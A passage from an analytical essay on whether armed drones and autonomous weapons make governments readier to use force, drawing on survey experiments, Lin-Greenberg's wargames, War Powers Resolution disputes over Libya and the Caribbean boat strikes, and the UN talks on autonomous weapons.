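Walsh and Schulzke also tested for moral hazard, the insurance term for the carelessness of people who no longer bear the consequences of their mistakes. If no soldier can die, the public might support attacks that are unnecessary or likely to fail. More than 1,100 people read about an American plan to help Iraqi troops hold a bridge against militants, using drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops. Half read that alternatives, such as flying in more Iraqi soldiers, would probably work, and half that they probably wouldn't. Support was 10 to 20 points lower when the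 alternatives were likely to work, and the drop was about as large for drones as for ground troops.

So people still cared about alternatives when drones were available, which counts against the strongest version of the worry. But they could care just as much about alternatives and be somewhat more willing to attack with drones. The experiment also didn't vary the chance of success, so it can't show whether drones increase support for operations that will probably fail.

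### When the weather decides

Walsh later questioned the main result himself. In *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020), McDonald and Walsh suspected that respondents who read about drones imagine a different conflict from those who read about paratroopers, because leaders may choose drones where the ground is especially dangerous for troops. They therefore led respondents to believe that the weather had determined whether the military would use drones or ground troops. Support for the attack then did not differ between drones and troops in any of their three experiments.

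A made-up example shows how the two designs can give different results. Suppose that nobody cares which weapon is used, and that 60 percent of people would support attacking a well-armed group but only 40 percent would support attacking a weak one. If readers assume that governments send drones against well-armed groups and troops against weak ones, the drone story gets 60 percent support and the troop story gets 40, so drones seem to add 20 points. If the story says that the weather decided which was sent, readers learn nothing about the enemy from the weapon. Assuming they think both kinds of enemy are equally likely, both stories then get 50 percent support and the 20-point difference disappears. If people did care about the danger to soldiers, some difference should remain, because paratroopers still face more danger than drone operators.

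But the weather could remove the difference in another way. Someone who reads that the government will send paratroopers to attack a terrorist base may wonder why it isn't using drones, and may blame it for taking a needless risk. Bad weather would be a good reason not to use them. If this explanation is right, people do care about soldiers' lives, but they mostly object to risking them without good reason.

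The weather design tests casualty aversion better because it changes the danger to soldiers while holding beliefs about the enemy steady. Its three null results give Sauer and Schörnig's thesis little support, although they cannot rule out a small effect. In real politics, however, leaders choose the weapon, and voters draw conclusions from that choice. The earlier design is closer to this, so it may better show what a president gains by announcing a drone strike instead of a ground raid.

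How long the gain in public support lasts depends on its cause. If people support drone strikes because they take drones as a sign of a dangerous enemy, they will stop doing so once the government uses drones for everything. In the example, support would drift from 60 percent back to 50. If people object to needless risk, the gain will last, and a government with many drones will find it harder to justify sending troops.

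### The same story in Europe

American attitudes to casualties may reflect Vietnam and the wars since, so the results may not hold elsewhere. In 2022, researchers gave the Yemen story to 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany, replacing the American forces with the respondents' own. On the scale from 1 to 7, average support was 3.77 for paratroopers and 4.00 for drones. Most of this small difference came from Poland, and there was no significant difference in Germany.

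The researchers also tested the effect of using drones separately from the effect of reassuring people about soldiers' safety, which Walsh and Schulzke had combined in their main experiment. Some respondents read only that the attack would use drones, while others also read that it would put none of their country's personnel at risk. Respondents rated how likely their country's soldiers were to die in the attack, again from 1 to 7. The average was 5.07 for paratroopers, 3.99 for drones and 3.46 for drones with the reassurance. Yet the reassurance barely changed support, which went from 4.00 to 4.06. If people backed drones because they expected fewer deaths, support should have risen when the reassurance lowered that expectation further. Perhaps the risk already seemed low enough, or perhaps casualty aversion explains less of the preference for drones than Walsh and Schulzke thought.

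Other respondents read that drone strikes have often killed civilians. This lowered support about twice as much as replacing paratroopers with drones and adding the reassurance had raised it. A warning that the targets might not be confirmed terrorists lowered support by nearly as much. So the wish to fight lawfully can reduce support for drones more than the safety of soldiers increases it.

### Machines that choose their targets

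The drones in these experiments do not choose whom to kill. Many people dislike the idea of machines making that choice, and their dislike could cancel out the appeal of keeping soldiers safer. In a Gallup poll reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent supported it. But such polls are hard to interpret because, as Duck of Minerva's *building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) points out, someone who opposes all weapons will also oppose autonomous ones.

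The experiment in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023) avoids this problem by making 999 Americans choose whether a commander fighting insurgents under a UN mandate should send a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. Respondents were at first substantially averse to the autonomous drone, but when they read that it was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target, opinion moved quickly in its favour. Telling them that military leaders would take responsibility for civilian deaths did not reduce the opposition, and there was only limited evidence that concern for human dignity increased it.

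In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues found that people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China responded similarly to information about targeting errors. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Support was highest in China, the only autocracy of the four. That doesn't fit the idea that democratic publics are especially drawn to autonomous weapons, although people in China may answer such questions cautiously.

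Much of the opposition therefore seems to depend on how well the weapons work. In *Morally Opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2020) had already suggested that attitudes to autonomous weapons may reflect doubts about their effectiveness as much as moral qualms. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. The least acceptable use in every country was a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average rating fell below the scale's midpoint only in Britain. Across the six uses, people's belief that AI benefits society predicted their support better than their views on military force did.

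These studies don't show whether people dislike autonomy more than they value keeping soldiers safe. Both drones in *Algorithmic Aversion?* keep soldiers out of danger, and Jungherr and colleagues did not vary the risk to soldiers. An experiment would have to vary autonomy and risk separately. For example, some respondents could choose between an autonomous drone and a remote-controlled one. Others could read that the enemy is jamming radio links, so that the only alternative to the autonomous drone is a crewed aircraft. If support for the autonomous drone were much higher in the jamming version, people would be accepting a machine's decision to kill to protect their own side.

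Autonomy may also have a political appeal unrelated to soldiers' safety. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) varied how much the machine did by itself in three experiments on a representative American sample. The more autonomous the machine, the less people blamed its operator for a mistake that killed civilians. This would help a government only if the blame did not shift to the commander or the president.

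In the Gallup poll, Americans' opinions changed when they were asked to suppose that another country was developing AI-enabled weapons. Sauer and Schörnig expect competition between states to drive autonomy, and the public also seems to respond to that competition.

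## What officials do in wargames and in real operations

Public support matters to the 2012 thesis only if it changes what governments do. Sauer and Schörnig predict that drones will lower the threshold for using force, and that the arms races that follow will bring more war and more deaths. The first prediction could be true even if the second is false. Governments with drones might start more clashes, but each clash might be less likely to escalate. The danger of a large war would then depend on which change was bigger.

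### When fighting gets cheaper

In the bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in a 1995 article, a state that loses less by fighting won't necessarily fight more. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1. Each would win a war with probability 0.5, and each would lose lives and money worth 0.2, whoever won. Each can therefore expect 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 from fighting, and prefers any peaceful share above 0.3 to war. Both prefer a peaceful split that gives the first state between 0.3 and 0.7, because the second then also gets more than 0.3.

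Now suppose the first state buys drones and its cost of war falls to 0.05. It can expect 0.45 from a war, so the range of acceptable splits shrinks to between 0.45 and 0.7. War need not follow, because both states still prefer any split within that range to fighting. If the first state held 0.35 of the territory before, it can now credibly threaten to attack, and the second state would do better to hand over another 0.1 than to fight, so territory can change hands without the drones being used.

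The danger is that a state may misjudge its rival's cost of fighting. Suppose the second state can make one final offer and doesn't know whether the first state's cost is 0.2 or 0.05. An offer of 0.45 guarantees peace and leaves the second state with 0.55. An offer of 0.3 leaves it with 0.7 if its rival's cost is high, but leads to war, which is worth only 0.3 to it, if the cost is low. On average, the lower offer gives the second state more whenever it thinks the chance of a low cost is below 37.5 percent. A government can therefore calculate sensibly and still end up at war because its rival's cost was lower than it thought likely.

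Drones may also reduce such misjudgements. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) cites a proposal called "deterrence by detection", in which drones watch an adversary's forces mobilise and so make surprise less likely. That should help states estimate military strength, but it helps less with estimating how many deaths a foreign president would accept, as in the example, because drones can't observe that.

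The model also assumes that the opponent has something to concede. A president deciding whether to kill a suspected terrorist is not bargaining with him. The president only has to judge whether the gain exceeds the cost, so a lower cost should lead to more attacks much more directly than in a conflict between states.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and an Air Force reserve officer, used wargames to study what happens after a crisis has begun. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each of which played one game. The teams acted as American planning staff during a dispute between Dakastan, a fictional US ally, and its neighbour Katunia. A Katunian missile had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage had fallen on the Katunian side. Four teams read that the aircraft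 was a Predator drone, while the other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. Each team had 30 minutes to write a plan for a senior commander.

All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, while none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended a strike anyway, the chance that all three would be in the crewed group is about 1 in 35.

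The drone teams suggested diplomatic protests, sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. One participant asked where to "bury the survivors", and his team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." Two of the three teams that lost a crew wanted to bomb Katunian military facilities, and the third planned to attack any forces that obstructed the recovery of the bodies. Anger played some part in these plans, but every team mostly discussed how to deter the next attack without starting a war. The drone teams worried more than Lin-Greenberg had expected that doing nothing would look weak, but they thought an airstrike was too much.

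He then put a similar story to 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average they chose milder responses to an attack on a drone than to one on a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. So the absence of deaths can't fully explain their restraint. They seem to consider an attack on a crewed aircraft more serious whether or not the pilot survives.

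These results have limits that matter for a thesis about democracy. The players were mostly soldiers, who don't face re-election, and all of them played from an American point of view. Nobody played Katunia, so the games could not show how it would have responded to an American strike. The games also began after the aircraft had been sent, so they give no evidence on whether drones make leaders more willing to send one.

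Two real incidents fit the wargames. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The comparison isn't clean, because a jet is worth more than a small drone and Russia may have been less patient the second time. But the price of the aircraft probably isn't the whole explanation. When Iran shot down an American drone worth 130 million dollars in 2019, the United States answered with a cyberattack, and President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if anyone had been aboard. Russia is an autocracy, yet it still reacted far more strongly to the loss of a crewed aircraft, so the restraint that drones allow does not seem to depend on having voters to answer to.

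### More clashes, smaller clashes

*The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) combines the wargames with surveys and case studies of American and Israeli operations. Lin-Greenberg concludes that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. He argues that escalation is less likely because drones collect intelligence that can head off a larger conflict, drone attacks offend the target state's honour less, and a government that loses a drone feels less need to retaliate. In the book, he imagines that the American spy plane the Soviet Union shot down in 1960 was a drone. He told Dizikes (2025), in *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, that the summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev would very likely have gone ahead if there had been no captured pilot to display.

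The first half of this conclusion supports Sauer and Schörnig. Lin-Greenberg uses the term "moral hazard" for leaders who launch operations because they have drones to send. The second half challenges their expectation that the spread of drones will end in larger wars, but doesn't refute it, because the expected number of wars depends on both how many incidents occur and how likely each one is to escalate. Suppose crewed aircraft cause 10 incidents a decade, each with a 2 percent chance of growing into a war, and drones cause 50, each with a 0.5 percent chance. The expected number of wars rises from 0.2 to 0.25, even though each incident is a quarter as likely to become a war. With 30 drone incidents, it would fall to 0.15. Nobody has good enough figures to say which case is closer to the truth, but another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggests that states are more willing to shoot at a drone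 if they expect no retaliation, which would increase the number of incidents.

Lin-Greenberg's evidence also concerns crises between states that can retaliate. It is much less informative about campaigns against people who cannot, where a conflict may kill hundreds while staying small by every measure of escalation. The evidence is also limited to machines that humans control. Officers on the drone teams had time to joke and argue before deciding that losing a Predator didn't justify a war. They might not have that time if software on the drone or its escorts returned fire immediately. Lin-Greenberg lists more autonomous drones among the unanswered questions.

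### Libya, the boats and the 60-day clock

For operations against weaker opponents, the evidence comes from the arguments that American governments make to Congress. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into "hostilities" without authorisation must report this within 48 hours and stop after 60 days unless Congress approves. The law does not define "hostilities".

As the 2012 paper noted, the Obama administration used the safety of American troops to argue that the 2011 Libya campaign needed no approval from Congress. Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* lists three other factors in that argument: the limited, supporting mission, the low risk of escalation and the limited means. Those means included Predator strikes and American aircraft that helped to suppress Libyan air defences, so the argument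 covered piloted aircraft as well as drones. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel disagreed with the argument, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved a text that called the operations hostilities.

The Trump administration went further than Obama with an argument that needed only one of his four factors, the safety of American forces. On 2 September 2025 it began killing people on boats in the Caribbean, and later in the Pacific, whom it accused of smuggling drugs. It reported the first attack to Congress two days later, which started the 60-day clock. When the 60 days ran out in early November, a senior official told the Washington Examiner that the law applies to placing service members "in harm's way" (*Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements to be regulated*, 2025). The official argued that the campaign did not amount to hostilities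 because it consisted of "precise strikes conducted largely by unmanned aerial vehicles", launched too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any American.

Critics have several replies that are strong together. The House committee that drafted the law wrote that it chose "hostilities" because the word was broader than "armed conflict", and the administration claims to be in an armed conflict with the cartels. Congress was also reacting to Nixon's bombing of Cambodia, so it can hardly have meant to exempt bombing. Presidents of both parties have reported as hostilities attacks that put few or no Americans at risk, including Clinton's cruise missile strikes of 1998 and Trump's own strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018. FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, adds that Congress treated the drone killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani as hostilities in a 2020 resolution, which Trump vetoed. Harrison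 (2026) argues in *The Boat Strikes Aren’t Part of a War. They’re Murder* that the debate over war powers misses the point because the president is ordering summary executions. This is close to Paul Kahn's view that force without mutual risk is a kind of policing, and police may not kill suspects merely for carrying drugs.

Congress has not stopped the strikes. Bloomberg Government's *House Blocks Limits on Strikes Against Venezuela for Second Time* (2025) reported that the House defeated two resolutions to restrain military action around Venezuela in December 2025, one of them by 211 votes to 213. On 3 January 2026, American forces entered Caracas and captured President Nicolás Maduro. Another attempt at restraint failed later that month, according to KSL's *Bid to rein in Trump's Venezuela war powers fails in House*. The raid shows that a campaign can widen because the stronger side wants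 more, even if no one has retaliated.

Senior House Democrats introduced a new resolution on the first anniversary of the boat strikes. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats said the military had killed at least 227 people by then. The strikes continued, and Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) reported that the attack of 30 November was the 73rd the government had disclosed, citing an Associated Press count of at least 246 dead. The next day Bert (2026), a retired Coast Guard admiral, argued in *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* that Congress could still end the campaign through the annual defence authorisation act.

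The House behaved differently over the war with Iran, in which American service members died. In June 2026 it voted 215 to 208 to block further strikes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and in July it approved a second resolution to end the war (NPR, *For a 2nd time, House approves resolution to end the war*, 2026). Casualty aversion would predict this contrast, but the Iran war was also far larger, and it was unpopular, so members had other reasons to vote against it.

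The record does establish that two administrations, one from each party, used the low risk to American forces to avoid a democratic check, the vote in Congress. The survey experiments could not detect this effect. They found that removing the danger to soldiers adds little to public support, but a president who uses a legal opinion to avoid that vote doesn't need more public support.

This does not show that drones caused the decision to strike. The Trump administration treated its first attack as reportable and made the new argument only when the deadline arrived two months later. Unless officials had planned to use the argument from the start, it better explains why the campaign continued than why it began. The administration could also have made nearly the same claim about crewed aircraft and missiles, because a smuggler's boat cannot threaten a bomber or a distant warship. The 1999 bombing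 of Kosovo tested the same law without relying on armed drones. Showing that drones mattered would require evidence that officials considered a crewed operation and rejected it as too dangerous.

### Remedies at home and in Geneva

Sauer and Schörnig put their hopes in public debate and arms control. Debate over the boat strikes has been loud but has not been enough, partly because the law critics cite depends on the word "hostilities," which the executive can reinterpret. Just Security has therefore called on Congress to define the term in the statute.

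Schleusener, in *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*, starts from Lin-Greenberg's book and proposes four rules that would restore some of the political cost that distance removes:

- Congress would have to renew the authority to use semiautonomous lethal weapons every two years.
- Agencies would publish a plan for preventing civilian harm before they deployed a new remote or AI-enabled system, and an independent inspector general would review it.
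- A named human would have to decide on every lethal action and leave written reasons.
- Any use of force against civilian vessels or non-state groups at sea would trigger a public report within a fixed time.

The renewal rule has the same weakness as the 60-day clock, because a government could deny that its weapons are "semiautonomous", and a Predator with a human pilot arguably isn't. The reporting rule looks harder to evade because it depends on who the target is, so a government cannot escape it by keeping its own people safe. But it would only keep Congress informed, and Congress already knows about the boat strikes. The rule requiring a named decision-maker would help courts and investigators after the fact, and it bears more directly on autonomous weapons than the other three rules.

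Sauer once looked to an international agreement to regulate autonomous weapons. In *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen*, written after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he considered it pointless to wait for one. The UN talks had begun in 2014 and proceed by consensus, and he thought the permanent members of the Security Council were highly unlikely to support a deal. He wanted Germany to adopt national rules first and then argue for them abroad. Under these rules, German forces would keep effective human control over their weapons and give up autonomous weapons designed solely to target people.

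Sauer says that keeping weapons under human control would not put Germany at a military disadvantage, which seems to conflict with the 2012 claim that waiting for a human becomes an "unacceptable military disadvantage". He reconciles the two by letting the degree of control vary with the situation. A frigate may fire automatically at incoming missiles, but when infantry use a loitering munition in a city, a human must choose the target. This works as long as the operator can communicate with the munition. If jamming of the kind common in Ukraine cut the link, the operator would have to give up the attack or break the rule. Sauer also warns of a "flash war", in which opposing algorithms escalate a clash before anyone can intervene, much as trading programs have caused sudden market crashes.

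His pessimism about the UN has held up so far. The states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the talks take place, met in Geneva in November 2026. Austria, Brazil and five other countries proposed to start negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. The United States instead suggested five years of discussion about optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three in the morning on the last night, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been deleted.

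ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the final text commits states to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but does not promise that the accord will be binding. The seven countries that wanted negotiations are all democracies, but so are the United States and Israel, which joined Russia in resisting binding rules. The countries' positions follow their stake in developing such weapons more closely than their form of government, as one would expect if military competition drives autonomy. Løvold concludes that supporters should now pursue a treaty outside the convention, where no single state could veto it, though Russia and the United States would be free to stay out.
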